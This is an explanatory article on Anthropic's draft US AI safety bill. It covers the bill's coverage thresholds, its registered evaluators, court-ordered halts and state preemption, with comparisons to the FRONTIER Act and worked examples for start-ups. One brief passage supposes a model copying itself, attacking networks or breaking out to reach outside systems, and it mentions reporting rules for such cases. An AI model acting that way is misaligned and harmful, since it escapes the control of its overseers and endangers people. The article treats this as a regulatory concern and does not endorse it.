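In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic was showing congressional offices its own bill. Anthropic told Reuters that it represented the proposals in the company's *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. Anthropic (2026) proposed there to cover a developer only if it meets two conditions:

1. It develops models that need more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
2. It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

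Anthropic's draft bill would require covered developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators would register with the department and regularly review each developer. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that developers could pay the evaluators, but the payment could not depend on the result of the review. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

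| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside reviewers | Auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Registered evaluators, without a licence |
| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | A federal judge in Washington, at the department's request |
| Harm that justifies it | Imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
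| State laws on disclosure, outside review and incidents | Overridden | Overridden |

Much of the criticism came from people who want stronger rules. Zvi Mowshowitz collected several responses in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill pretty reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, with almost no rulemaking power. He expected that, without licences, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome review. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the bill would stop state courts from suspending a dangerous model and set a very high bar for federal courts to do so.

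One reason to limit these powers is that a president who disliked a particular developer could abuse them, as Bullock acknowledged. A government order had recently forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models. A judge would protect a company against such abuse, but a court hearing takes time, and a model that is copying itself or attacking a network could do great damage in the meantime.

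Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, promised to revise the preemption language in the company's draft bill so that states would keep an important role in matters such as standards for evaluators. In the same statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he noted that the draft lets a court halt a model's internal use and requires a report when a model breaks out and reaches outside systems.

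### Would it reach start-ups?

24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces Sacks's post of 17 October, in which he found some of the ideas potentially reasonable for "true frontier companies". But he warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" because of its 10^25 threshold.

SB 1047 associated 10^26 operations with a cost of $100 million. At that rate, 10^25 operations would cost about $10 million, which many start-ups can afford. His prediction would therefore be reasonable under a compute test alone.

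The size condition changes this, if the bill keeps it as Anthropic's description implies. Consider three companies:

| Company | Largest model | Yearly AI revenue | Yearly AI research spending | Covered under Anthropic's conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical start-up | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | $60 million | $200 million | No |
| Heavily funded laboratory | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | None | $1.5 billion | Yes |
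| Established software firm | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | $800 million | $700 million | Yes |

The FRONTIER Act would cover none of these companies, because their models are below 10^26. Anthropic's proposal therefore reaches further, but mostly to rich companies. Cesar Fernandez, who leads Anthropic's relations with state governments, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED countered that a few promising start-ups arguably could, given the billions that a competitive model now costs.

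Sacks's warning is strongest about what the rules could eventually cover. The framework adjusts its revenue threshold for inflation but does not mention adjusting the $1 billion threshold for research spending, so more companies may exceed it as budgets grow. It also calls for a yearly review of the criteria and suggests that a capability threshold may later make sense. Without a size condition, that threshold could cover a small company with one dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act protects start-ups better against such expansion, because its rulemaking clause lets officials raise the thresholds and does not mention lowering them.
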